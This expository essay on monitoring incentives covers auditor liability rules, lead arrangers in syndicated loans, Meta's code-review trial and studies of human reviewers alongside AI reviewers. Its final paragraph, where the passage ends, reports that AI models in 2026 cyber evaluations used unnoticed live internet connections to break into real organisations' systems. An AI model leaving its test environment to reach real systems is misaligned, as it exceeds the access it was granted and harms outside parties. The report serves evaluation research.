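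Ewert concludes from a group of models, including Narayanan's *An Analysis of Auditor Liability Rules* (1994), that a vague standard can work better. When an auditor is unsure what a court will accept, extra work both makes errors rarer and makes the court less likely to call the audit negligent. Suppose a lone monitor misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and a court then finds it negligent with the same probability. The monitor minimises expected damages plus the cost of its effort, D(1 − p)² + Dp². It chooses p = 1/2, as it would under strict liability, but its expected damages are 0.25 D instead of 0.5 D.

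### Investors and managers react too

In the main models of proportionate liability for auditors, a single auditor shares fault with the manager who misstated the accounts. These models show how a liability rule changes what auditing firms have at stake, but not how two firms would divide the work.

Proportionate liability can discourage investors from suing, although it might also make the auditor work harder, because careful work can also reduce its share of the blame. *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule* (Chan and Pae, 1998) accounts for investors' decision whether to sue. In an invented example, investors have lost 100, a lawsuit costs them 30, and they have an even chance of winning. The manager is bankrupt. If the auditor would owe the full amount, the investors' expected recovery is 50, so they sue. If the auditor would owe only 40%, their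 expected recovery is 20, less than the cost of the lawsuit, so they don't.

In Chan and Pae's model, proportionate liability makes lawsuits less frequent but does not end them. The weaker threat of a lawsuit outweighs the auditor's wish to reduce its share of the damages, so audit effort falls, and fees can fall too. Society can still be better off if joint and several liability had made auditors spend more on checking than the better information was worth.

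In Hillegeist's 1999 model, as Ewert describes it, the manager reacts instead. If the auditor's share of the damages is small, the manager bears most of them and reports honestly, so the auditor has little to do. If the share is large, the manager always overstates profits and the auditor works excessively. In between, the manager overstates some of the time. Joint and several liability then makes the auditor work harder but costs a bankrupt manager nothing extra. Investors trust the accounts more, so the share price responds more strongly to reported profit and the manager gains more from an overstatement the auditor misses.

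Joint and several liability can make the accounts less accurate even when it improves the audit. Suppose that under proportionate liability the manager overstates profits 12% of the time and the auditor misses 40% of the overstatements, so 4.8% of accounts are wrong. If under joint and several liability the manager overstates profits 20% of the time and the auditor misses 30% of the overstatements, 6% are wrong.

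A later model, *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes*, further limits the case for proportionate liability. A rule that greatly reduces the auditor's liability lowers the risk of undetected fraud when the auditor chooses only how hard to work, but this result does not hold when the evidence is inconclusive and the auditor must also judge what it means.

### The American reform of 1995

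The main evidence on changing the liability rule comes from the United States, where the *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* replaced joint and several liability with a form of proportionate liability for most defendants in securities cases. Defendants who knowingly broke the law remained liable for the whole loss. The others could still have to cover part of what a bankrupt co-defendant owed.

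Two studies examined whether auditors had warned about companies that then went bankrupt. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarised the first, which covered 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After adjusting for financial stress, size and other differences, the study found that auditors were less likely to have given a warning after the reform. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) extended the period to 2001 and the sample to 694 companies. It found the same decline, which was largest among the Big 6, the six largest audit firms at the time.

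Both samples contained only companies that failed, so neither could show whether auditors also gave fewer false alarms about companies that survived.

Lee and Mande, in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, compared abnormal accruals at 2,600 companies in the three years before and after the reform. Accruals that raised profits increased among clients of the Big 6 but not among clients of smaller firms. This fits a weaker threat of lawsuits, because the reform mattered most to the largest firms. But managers of large companies could also have had other reasons to inflate profits in the late 1990s, such as a booming stock market.

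The reform changed much more than the division of damages. FindLaw's *The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* lists stricter requirements for bringing and proving a case, a limit on damages and protection for companies' forecasts. St. Eve and Pilz's *The Fault Allocation Provisions of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* notes a large rise in the share of securities fraud cases that courts dismissed. The law also gave auditors new duties to disclose fraud, which could have made them more careful. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, and auditors may have responded mainly to the lower chance of ending up in court.

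Boone, Khurana and Raman (2011), in *Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals*, tried to separate the effect of the threat of lawsuits from that of other events of the period, using 28,289 yearly observations from 1989 to 2007 and 67 lawsuits against the largest audit firms. Inflated profits attract lawsuits, but the fear of lawsuits makes auditors resist inflated profits, so a simple comparison can hide both effects. Such a comparison showed no link between the risk of a lawsuit and accruals. When they estimated both effects together, clients that posed a greater legal risk had lower abnormal accruals. The reform had reduced this risk, and it seemed to have raised accruals only by doing so.

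Boone and colleagues' method relies on company characteristics that affect lawsuits but not accruals, such as the pattern of daily share returns. They chose these based on earlier research and economic intuition. If companies whose managers inflate profits also have unusual share returns, the estimate is wrong. Even if it is right, it concerns the total threat of litigation, not the proportionate rule.

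Auditors' legal risk also kept changing after 1995. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found fewer shareholder lawsuits against auditors each year and more dismissals. Better audits could not fully explain the decline, so they considered whether Supreme Court decisions narrowing investors' right to sue had contributed. Share-price studies differ on whether investors gained from the 1995 reform. Ewert cites two that found gains and one that found losses, and they disagree largely about which dates to examine.

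A more recent study benefits from states having changed the law at different times. Between 2000 and 2015, some states rejected the audit interference rule, under which a client's own negligence seldom reduced what it could recover from its auditor. Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found that affected companies then paid higher audit fees and became less likely to restate their accounts (Fox School of Business, *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*). Shifting liability from the auditor to the client seems to have made clients demand better audits. This supports Hillegeist's view that the manager's stake matters as well as the auditor's, although fewer restatements can also mean that fewer errors were found.

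### France and the European recommendation of 2008

According to Ewert, Spain was the only one of the 25 EU countries with proportionate liability for auditors in 2006, and only Austria, Belgium, Germany, Greece and Slovenia capped damages. French joint auditors therefore faced uncapped joint and several liability. If only one firm was careless, it could not recover any of the damages from its partner. However, because the firms must review each other's work, a serious error by one may put both at fault. This gives each firm a stake in its partner's half of the audit, but it can also let the firm that made the error recover part of the damages from the firm that missed it.

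In June 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, except for deliberate breaches of duty. States could set a cap, adopt proportionate liability or let companies and auditors agree on a limit by contract. The Commission was mainly concerned that a huge claim might destroy one of the Big Four and leave large companies with too few auditors to choose from.

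The study by London Economics and Ewert counted 16 outstanding claims or potential claims of more than €160 million against large audit firms in the EU, five of them above €785 million. Commercial insurance would have covered less than 5% of the larger claims in some countries. The study estimated that Europe's largest audit firm could survive a single claim of about €540 million once its network's own insurance was used up.

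Less evidence was available on whether limiting liability makes audits worse. Only Spain used proportionate liability, so London Economics and Ewert could not compare the two rules and tested caps instead. They examined accruals at 2,107 companies in 17 countries and found no consistent difference. In their survey, 99% of Big Four respondents thought investors would see no difference in accounts audited under limited liability. Investors were divided. The share who expected less reliable accounts is 55% in the study's text but 45% in its table.

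In the Commission's 2007 public consultation, 66% of the 85 replies supported a limit and 29% opposed one. Slightly more than half of the support came from the audit profession, whose respondents were all in favour. *Auditors' Multi-Layered Liability Regime* later objected that the recommendation assumed the law already frightened auditors too much, an idea drawn from American class actions.

A cap also affects large and mid-sized firms differently. Ewert concluded that a cap low enough to persuade mid-sized firms to take on large clients might be too low to keep the Big Four careful. In a joint audit by one firm of each kind, a low cap would also reduce what the large firm has to pay when the mid-sized firm cannot, which would weaken the large firm's reason to examine the other's work.

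## Syndicated loans: who watches the borrower

A lender's stake is easier to measure than an auditor's. Researchers can only estimate an auditor's stake because it depends partly on what a court might award years later. In a syndicated loan, several lenders fund one borrower under a single contract, and each bears any loss in proportion to its share. One bank, the lead arranger, organises the loan, and the other lenders expect it to watch the borrower for them.

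*Do Lead Arrangers Retain Their Lead Shares?* (Blickle, Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2020) describes how a syndicated loan is made. A company invites banks to bid to arrange the loan. The winning bank investigates the company, drafts the terms and offers shares in the loan to other banks and to investment funds. It then usually keeps the list of lenders and passes on the borrower's payments, and it often handles the flow of information between the borrower and the lenders.

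Lenders watch a borrower by reading its accounts, and Mora (2010), in *Lender Exposure and Effort in the Syndicated Loan Market*, also counts intervention, such as renegotiating the loan when the borrower's condition worsens. The contract usually gives lenders that power through covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet, such as a minimum net worth. All the lenders benefit if one of them acts early, so they can free-ride on each other.

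### When sharing a loan increases monitoring

Splitting a loan does not always reduce monitoring, because a bank that lends mostly other people's money may already have little at stake. *Multiple-Bank Lending* (Carletti, Cerasi and Daltung, 2007) models banks that can share loans to spread their risks. In this model, sharing increases the monitoring of each borrower if the benefit of spreading risk outweighs the losses from free-riding and duplicated checks.

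Suppose a bank has 20 of its own money and 80 from depositors, and lends all 100 to one company. If the company fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 20 and the depositors, or whoever insures them, lose 80. Now suppose ten such banks each lend 10 to each of ten companies. When one company fails, each bank loses 10, which it can cover from its own money. If no more than two of the ten companies fail, the banks together bear the whole loss on each loan, instead of a fifth of it.

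The table uses these stakes in the earlier example of a single flaw, which here is a problem at the borrower that a lender could catch in time.

| Lenders | Stake of each | Problem missed |
|---|---|---|
| One bank with 20 of its own money | 20% | 90% |
| Ten banks sharing the loan | 10% | 69% |
| One bank with 100 of its own money | 100% | 50% |

Sharing the loan helps when a single bank would have little of its own money at risk, but does harm when that bank could have covered the loss alone. In this example, ten banks do better than one if the single bank's own money covers less than about 61% of the loan. If monitoring costs twice as much, the threshold rises to about 75%, because each of the ten banks then monitors so little that the others can hardly rely on it.

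The 2007 model likewise predicts more shared lending when banks are small relative to the loans and when monitoring is expensive. It also predicts more sharing when borrowers are less profitable. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) mentions an earlier model by Carletti in which sharing has another benefit, since dividing the work can make monitoring cheaper, as in the joint audit models.

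### Why it matters whether lenders see each other's work

Khalil, Martimort and Parigi's own model concerns a different task, getting a borrower to hand over money it has already earned. Two lenders each provide half the funds for a project, and only the borrower learns the profit, θ. If the lenders monitor with efforts p₁ and p₂, they can prove and recover a fraction of it equal to

q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

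which they split equally. This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent searchers finds a flaw.

Before anyone knows the profit, each lender also offers the borrower a menu in which a larger payment comes with less monitoring. A borrower with a high profit prefers to pay more, because monitoring takes a fraction of its profit. The threat of monitoring thus keeps a successful borrower from claiming a low profit.

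The amount of monitoring depends on whether the lenders can verify each other's efforts. In each case, a lender monitors up to the point where

C′(p) = (1 − p) × B

where C′(p) is the cost of a little more effort and B measures the incentive to monitor. If B is zero or negative, the lender does not monitor at all. Write F(θ) for the probability that profit is no higher than θ, f(θ) for its density, and H for (1 − F)/f. H measures how much the lenders gain from more profitable borrowers, who find it less attractive to pretend they earned only θ, when monitoring at θ increases.

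If the two lenders act as one, B equals H. If they write separate contracts but can verify each other's monitoring, B equals 2H, so they monitor more than a single lender would. The borrower wants to pay less in return for accepting more monitoring. Because both menus depend on total monitoring, the payment to the partner falls too, which covers half of this compensation. This saving exactly offsets the half of the recovered profit that goes to the partner. Each lender therefore gains as much from extra monitoring as a single lender would, but bears only half its cost.

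If neither lender can see what the other does, each menu can depend only on that lender's own monitoring. Write r for the increase in the partner's monitoring when this lender's rises by one unit. The incentive becomes

B = H(1 + r) − (θ/2)(1 − r)

If r were 1, this would be the same as in the visible case. But Khalil and colleagues show that r is less than 1, which is how free-riding appears in their model. The partner still takes half of what the extra monitoring recovers but covers less than half of the borrower's compensation.

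Suppose profit is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, so H is 200 − θ. The table shows B for two levels of profit, with assumed values of r.

| Arrangement | Profit of 120 | Profit of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders act as one | 80 | 40 |
| Separate contracts, visible effort | 160 | 80 |
| Hidden effort, r = 1/2 | 90 | 20 |
| Hidden effort, r close to 0 | 20 | below zero |

Lenders always monitor less when their effort is hidden than when it is visible, but not always less than a single lender would. In the model, r depends on what the lenders expect of each other, so many outcomes are possible. In some, the lenders monitor too little at every level of profit, while in others they monitor too much when profit is low and too little when it is high. Above some level of profit, they stop monitoring and collect a fixed payment, as in an ordinary loan.

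Unlike the two searchers in the earlier illustration, these lenders increase their efforts together. Each lender commits to a menu, and the borrower chooses from both. When one lender will take a larger share of the profit, the borrower has less to lose from the other's monitoring and accepts more of it. If the lenders' efforts reinforced each other instead of overlapping, the borrower would accept less, and hidden effort would lead to even less monitoring.

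"Too much" here means more than the lenders would choose if they acted together. Monitoring in this model only moves money from the borrower to the lenders, so all of it is wasteful for society. In Carletti, Cerasi and Daltung's model, by contrast, monitoring makes the project more likely to succeed. Visible effort might therefore be valuable where monitoring prevents losses, even if it also causes some duplication.

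### One monitor with a share of the loan

A syndicate avoids much of this by having the lead arranger monitor the borrower. Khalil and colleagues add that the lead keeps the other lenders from making separate deals with the borrower, which cause the excessive monitoring in their model. However, the lead pays for the monitoring and receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose a syndicate lends $300 million and would lose half of it in a default. Monitoring costs the lead $1 million and lowers the probability of default from 5% to 3%, which saves the lenders $3 million on average. The lead will monitor only if it holds at least a third of the loan. If the borrower's affairs are hard to follow and monitoring costs $2 million, the lead must hold at least two thirds. A fee paid at signing doesn't encourage monitoring, because the lead receives it whether it monitors or not.

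Holmström's theorem implies that even a lead bank with a sufficient share in this example would monitor too little if it could vary its effort. But the other lenders at least know which bank should be monitoring and can see how much that bank stands to lose.

Syndicates seem to follow this logic. Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, related the structure of American syndicates to how much outsiders could learn about the borrower. When borrowers were opaque, the lead kept a larger share and fewer lenders held the loan. The other lenders also tended to be located nearer to such borrowers and to have lent to them before, so they may have done some of the monitoring themselves.

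Large shares could also reassure lenders who fear that the lead is passing on a loan it knows is poor. But a lead that had arranged an earlier loan for the same borrower kept a smaller share of the next one. If hidden knowledge were the main worry, the share should have grown, since such a lead knows more about the borrower than a newcomer does. The smaller share fits a worry about effort better, because a familiar borrower takes less work to monitor. Sufi's results show what lenders ask for, but they don't show whether a larger share makes the lead more careful.

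### Does a larger share prevent defaults?

If lenders make the lead bank keep more of a risky loan, large lead shares will go together with defaults even if they make the lead work harder. Comparing loans with large and small lead shares therefore cannot directly show whether a larger share makes the lead work harder, so Mora looked for differences in share unrelated to the borrower. Banks set internal limits on how much they will lend to any one borrower, and a bank with a low limit keeps less of a loan whatever it thinks of the company. Among 52 American banking companies that disclosed such a limit, it ranged from 7% to 100% of the legal maximum.

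Mora estimated each lead's limit from how much it had kept of other loans in the previous three years, and used that estimate to predict its share of the next loan. The study covered 6,204 loans to American companies from 1990 to 2006. The lead kept 28% of the loan on average, and the borrower later defaulted in 7% of cases.

A simple comparison showed almost no link between the lead lender's share of a loan and default. Using only the differences in share predicted by lending limits, Mora estimated that a share one standard deviation (18 percentage points) larger lowered the probability of default by 3 points. This effect is large compared with the average default probability of 7%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of 0.2. The estimate was larger and clearly significant when Mora combined all the loans to each borrower.

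The method fails if banks with high limits also choose better borrowers or are better at monitoring them. Mora adjusted for the banks' size and financial condition in part of the analysis, and a statistical test showed no conflict between two versions of the limit. But both versions came from the same banks' past lending, so they could share the same flaw.

Mora compared term loans with credit lines to separate effort from hidden knowledge. A term loan is paid out at the start, whereas a credit line lets the company borrow when it needs to, and the bank can restrict access if the company weakens. Monitoring should therefore matter more for credit lines. The estimated effect of the lead's share was larger for credit lines (−0.216) than for term loans (−0.127), and only the credit-line estimate was statistically significant. This supports the monitoring explanation but does not establish that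 the two effects differ.

The same problem affects the comparison of loans with and without financial covenants. The effect was −0.197 with covenants and −0.091 without, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.155, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021), in *Bank Monitoring*, measured monitoring directly, whereas Mora inferred it from defaults. Banks typically demanded information from borrowers at least once a month, and about 20% of loans involved more active monitoring, such as site visits or outside appraisals. Lead banks monitored more when they had stronger incentives. This is the most direct evidence that a bank's stake in a loan affects how much it monitors, although banks may also keep larger shares of loans they expect to need monitoring.

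### Lead banks that sell their share

Most of this research measures the lead's share when the lenders sign the contract. Blickle and colleagues tracked the share afterwards, using a confidential register kept by American bank supervisors. Their sample covered 71,007 loans to 25,839 borrowers between 1993 and 2018. They first circulated the paper as *The Myth of the Lead Arranger's Share* and revised it in January 2026 under its present title.

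A loan counted as sold if the lead lender held less than 0.5% of it. Soon after signing, leads had sold only 3% of credit lines and 12% of the term loans meant for banks, but 48% of those meant for institutional investors, such as loan funds. In this last group, the lead's average share was 47% in the contract data but 13% among loans observed within ten days of signing. The average number of lenders rose from 5 to about 180. Many buyers had agreed to their purchases before signing, and some waited until afterwards for tax reasons.

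Lead banks had sold less than 3% of the outstanding loan volume in 1995, compared with about 40% in recent years. They were about as likely to sell as the other banks in the syndicate.

Blickle and colleagues compared sold and retained loans with similar interest margins, arranged by the same lead and observed at the same date. They left out loans already in trouble when the register first recorded them. Sold loans were 1.3 percentage points less likely to miss payments later, against an average of 2.4%. They should have been more likely to miss payments if the retained share were all that kept a lead careful. For term loans alone, the difference was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 points less likely to 0.6 points more likely. Bank examiners' ratings showed a similar pattern.

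This is strong evidence against a large surge in bad loans, but weaker evidence that selling loans doesn't harm monitoring. Neither the leads selling loans nor the investors buying them choose at random. When the price of a borrower's other loans fell by 1% during the syndication, the lead became about one percentage point less likely to sell the new loan, so leads end up with some loans that nobody else wanted.

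A hypothetical example shows how this could hide an effect. Suppose that bad news arrives about 10 of 100 loans before the sale. Those 10 have a 12% chance of default, and the other 90 have a 2% chance. The lead sells 40 of the good loans and keeps the remaining 60 loans, including the 10 with bad news. If selling makes no difference, 2% of the sold loans and 3.7% of the retained ones default. If selling weakens monitoring enough to raise the default rate on the sold loans by half, to 3%, they still default less often than the retained ones.

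The results are also compatible with Mora's. Mora found the clearest effect for credit lines, which leads rarely sell, and excluded shares in term loans meant for institutional investors from the main measure of the lead's stake. Leads may be keeping the loans where their monitoring matters most.

### What could replace the retained share

A lead that sells a term loan often still has money at stake with the same borrower. About half of all term loans come with a credit line, which the lead usually keeps, and a default on one loan normally counts as a default on the others. The lead's total exposure to the borrower was practically zero at some point for 17% of institutional term loans, a much smaller share than the lead had sold.

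But a bank has less at stake in a credit line than in a term loan of the same size. Specific collateral often backs the credit line, and after a default lenders typically recover 95% of it, compared with 80% of a term loan. A bank with $100 million in each would then lose $5 million on the credit line and $20 million on the term loan. However, companies tend to draw on their credit lines when they are in trouble, so the bank's exposure can grow just as monitoring becomes most useful.

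The lead also bears risk before the sale. It often promises the borrower a maximum interest margin, then spends about 45 days finding investors. If they refuse the loan at that price, the lead has to keep it or sell at a loss. In 2019, Deutsche Bank took a loss on a $340 million loan for the buyout of the grocery chain Smart & Final after investors rejected the original terms, according to a Financial Times report cited by Blickle and colleagues. This risk gives the lead a good reason to investigate a company before lending, but no reason to keep watching it for the next five years once the loan has been sold.

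Reputation could supply that reason, because a lead must sell its next loan to many of the same investors. Among 23 large arrangers, a bank whose share of non-paying loans was 10 percentage points higher had a market share 0.76 points lower in the same year. The average market share was 2.74%, so that gap would be more than a quarter of a typical bank's business. However, a 10-point increase is very large when borrowers ever stop paying on fewer than 3% of loans. A one-point increase would correspond to a loss of less than 3% of the bank's business. A bank with many bad loans may also choose to lend less.

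The lead may also need less of a stake because monitoring costs it less. Chen, Lee, Neuhann and Saidi (2023), in *Less Bank Regulation, More Non-Bank Lending*, say that universal banks, which combine lending with other financial services, monitor well despite keeping small shares. A bank that also handles a company's share or bond issues learns about the company through that work. In the example of the $300 million loan, halving the cost of monitoring to $500,000 would lower the share the lead must keep from a third to a sixth. The lead would still need a stake, so lower monitoring costs alone cannot explain why a lead with no stake would act on what it learns. Profit from its other business with the company might explain this, if the bank would lose that profit when the company failed.

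Covenants can also make monitoring easier, because a breach gives lenders a clear signal and the right to intervene. But somebody still has to check whether the borrower has met the conditions, and covenants seem to be most useful to a lender with a reason to check. When Mora used lending limits to predict the lead's share, a share one standard deviation larger made a financial covenant about 4 percentage points more likely. Simple comparisons show the opposite pattern, with smaller lead shares on loans that have more covenants, as we would expect if covenants replaced the lead's own effort.

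Lenders have increasingly put covenants that require regular checks in credit lines but not in institutional term loans. The funds that buy the term loans therefore rely on the banks that provide the credit lines to notice trouble and intervene. This saves hundreds of investors from doing the same work, but because the banks have the safer claim, they may be satisfied with the borrower's condition when the funds already have reason to worry.

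## Code review at Meta: naming one reviewer instead of a team

A loan syndicate has a lead bank, but a programmer at a software company can ask a whole team to review code without naming anyone in it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a randomised trial to test the effect of having its review system name one reviewer.

In code review, programmers other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the shared code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual steps. The change's author prepares it, adds a short description and selects reviewers, who receive a notification. Each reviewer reads the change separately, comments on it, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more work.

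At Meta, a programmer who changes code can ask individuals, a team or both to review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* why programmers often choose only a team. All the company's programmers work in one shared store of code, so they often change code that another team owns, and they may not know who in that team understands it. Sometimes they don't mind who does the review. Only one reviewer has to accept the change for it to go forward, so the team needs only one volunteer.

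### Waiting for a colleague to act

The bystander effect is the tendency of people in a group to act late, or not at all, when nobody in particular is responsible. When a code review is assigned to a team, everyone on the team may see the notification and assume a colleague will deal with it.

A bystander differs from a free-rider in being unsure who will act, and may be willing to do the whole review once it is clearly hers. A free-rider may know that the job is his but do less of it because others are checking too. Naming one reviewer removes the bystander's uncertainty, but that reviewer can still skim the change if he trusts the automated tests to catch any error. The volunteer's dilemma has elements of both problems, since each member calculates whether to wait without knowing what the others will do.

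In code review, the bystander effect should mainly delay the start of a review, while free-riding should mainly make the reviewer less careful. The Meta trial measured this delay well, but it was a poor test of how carefully people reviewed.

### What the trial found

The trial ran in spring 2023 and covered 12,500 authors, split evenly into two groups. In one group, changes that an author had sent only to a team remained assigned to the team alone. In the other, the system also named one person, picked at random from its top three recommended reviewers. It ranked candidates mostly by how long they had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how often they had been asked to review changes, and gave little weight to whether they had worked on the same files.

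Naming a person cut the time in review by 11.6%. This includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under review, but not the time its author spends reworking it. Reviewers did not spend detectably more or less time looking at each change (p = 0.37). One developer objected that naming people would take their attention away from other reviews. Rigby and colleagues therefore checked the changes that already had a named reviewer, and found no significant slowdown. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

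Two earlier trials at Meta suggest that better recommendations alone do not have this effect. In spring 2022, new software increased how often one of the top three candidates took part in a review, from 59% of changes to 73%. In winter 2023, another version steered authors towards less busy reviewers. Neither version detectably shortened the time in review. In both trials, the author still decided whom to ask. However, the trials were not limited to changes sent only to a team, so an improvement for those changes could have gone undetected.

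Meta assigned authors to the two groups at random, so the trial is strong evidence that naming a person speeds up the response. The size of the effect is less certain, because the same reviewers could receive work from both groups. If they first reviewed the changes that named them, the other group's changes would have waited longer than usual, and the difference between the groups would overstate the gain from naming somebody on every change. The check on changes that already had a named reviewer does not settle whether this happened, because it leaves out the team-only changes in the comparison group.

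The trial also does not show why people responded faster. Naming a reviewer tells that person it is their turn, and it lets everybody see who is late. A team member who had been deliberately waiting for a colleague to do the work would also have reason to stop waiting.

The trial also does not show that the checking became more thorough, because Meta did not measure how many defects reviewers found or missed. It tracked the time spent on each change only to make sure reviewers were not approving work without reading it. Rigby and colleagues give no estimate or range for the effect on review time, so a modest fall in care could have gone unnoticed.

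The unchanged viewing time is also weak evidence against free-riding. If team members had been skimming because a colleague might look too, named reviewers should have looked for longer. But when one acceptance is enough, many of these changes in either group may have had only one reader, who had no colleague's review to rely on.

### Do more reviewers find more defects?

An older experiment did count defects. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to pieces of new code for a telephone switching system at Lucent Technologies. They recorded 88 inspections over 18 months. Reviewers read the code alone and listed the problems they saw, then met the author to agree on a common list. Some code went through two separate inspections by different reviewers.

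In single inspections, two reviewers found more defects per line than one, but four found no more than two, although the four spent more hours in total. Free-riding in preparation doesn't seem to explain this, because Porter and colleagues saw no difference between groups of two and four in how many defects each reviewer found alone. Reviewers seldom found the same defects, so a group of four should have brought a longer list to the meeting. Larger groups seem to have lost part of that advantage in the meetings, where they dismissed more of the reported problems, possibly including real ones.

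Two people who inspected the same code in separate sessions also found no more defects than two people who shared a session, so there is no sign that sharing a session made anyone lazier.

There were only seven single inspections by one reviewer, 26 by two and 13 by four, so a moderate amount of free-riding could have gone undetected. Each reviewer also submitted a personal list of defects, which made individual contributions more visible than in Holmström's model. A team whose members only click "accept" might therefore behave differently.

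Records from ordinary software projects cover far more reviews, but the number of reviewers in them is not randomly assigned. A 2014 study by Andrew Meneely and colleagues, summarised on the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* page, examined 159,254 reviews and 667 security flaws in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a flaw that reviewers had missed, even after adjusting for file size. Files were less likely to contain such a flaw if their reviewers had experience with earlier security fixes.

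Risky code gets more reviewers, so the first result does not mean that extra reviewers do harm. Suppose a project has 900 ordinary files and 100 risky ones, and that having many reviewers halves the chance of a flaw in either kind.

| Files | Few reviewers | Many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 810 files, 2% flawed | 90 files, 1% flawed |
| Risky | 20 files, 20% flawed | 80 files, 10% flawed |
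| All | 830 files, 2.4% flawed | 170 files, 5.2% flawed |

The files with many reviewers are more than twice as likely to have a flaw, even though the extra reviewers prevented half of the flaws in them. Adjusting for size removes this bias only if size accounts for most of what makes a file risky.

The bias can also run the other way. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated an earlier analysis and extended it to Chrome. Changes that reviewers had not discussed tended to belong to files with many past defects, so a lack of discussion could appear to cause defects in files that were already prone to them. The estimated effect of reviewing changed greatly with the choice of variables, and models without review measures predicted defects at least as well as models with them, so we cannot tell from data of this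 kind whether reviewers free-ride.

### When an AI reviewer has already commented

In many projects an AI system now also comments on a change, often before a person reads it. If people rely on those comments, they could do less checking of their own.

At one software company, people read a smaller share of the changes once it began using AI reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. During this period the company set out to double its output with AI.

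| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Free-riding is only one possible reason. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This looks more like people running out of time than doing less. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, so under its own rules people did not have to look at those changes.

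He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after changes written with AI. But neither measure counts unnoticed defects, and a company whose staff read less of the code may also notice fewer defects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers of open-source AI projects have also written fewer comments per line over time, both on changes with traces of AI writing and on those without. This trend does not isolate the effect of AI reviewers.

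In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) tracked 689 maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, before and after they began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, and compared them with 1,902 who never used it. After adoption, maintainers checked about 10% more changes, with about 14% more review comments on each. This does not look like the AI crowding out human review, although the comment count may include the AI's own comments. Changes written by people also went through slightly faster. The AI may have caught problems early, or the maintainers may have looked less closely, and the study has no data on defects to show which. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who expected more work may have been keener to do so.

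Only a controlled experiment shows whether reviewers find known faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers had no help in a third of the reviews, started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4) in another third, and in the rest received a complete list of the planted faults, presented as the work of an AI.

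ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. Together, the developers and the AI would have found about 71% if people had searched as they did without help and the AI's finds had been independent of theirs. The developers mostly stayed near the lines the AI had flagged, and their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without help. They did not save time, because they had to check whether the AI was right. A measure of viewing time like Meta's would therefore not have detected this change in where people looked.

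The experiment was too small to show how much the AI review helped or harmed. If developers found 50% of the faults without the AI review, the statistical model is compatible with their finding anything from about 33% to 66% with it. In the earlier illustration with one flaw, a reviewer who bears the full loss would also make less effort alongside an AI that finds 42% of flaws. The reviewer's own chance of finding the flaw would drop from 50% to 29%, but the chance that at least one of them finds it would be 59%. The experiment's results are consistent with both this useful division of labour and a complete loss of the AI's contribution.

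GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a better AI reviewer would leave fewer faults for people to miss. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. The habit seen in the experiment may be common, since 57% of 1,202 developers in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had used AI comments to understand a change or to guide their attention.

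This kind of guidance can narrow what people check. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that over 95% of AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked about testing and what the code was meant to do.

No study seems to have measured whether more defects get through at a company when people review code that an AI has already reviewed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists both parts of such a study as future work: controlled tests of how far reviewers defer to AI, and records of later defects.

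Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own, which would keep the first reading independent. It would not help with changes that nobody reads, which had reached about a third of the total at the company He and colleagues studied.

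## The 2026 AI cyber tests with an unnoticed internet connection

AI developers often hire outside evaluators to help test their models. One evaluator, the security company Irregular, builds simulated computer networks in which a model tries to break into a target, so that the developer can judge how useful the model would be to a hacker. In 2026 some of these networks had live internet connections that nobody had noticed, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used them to enter real organisations' systems.

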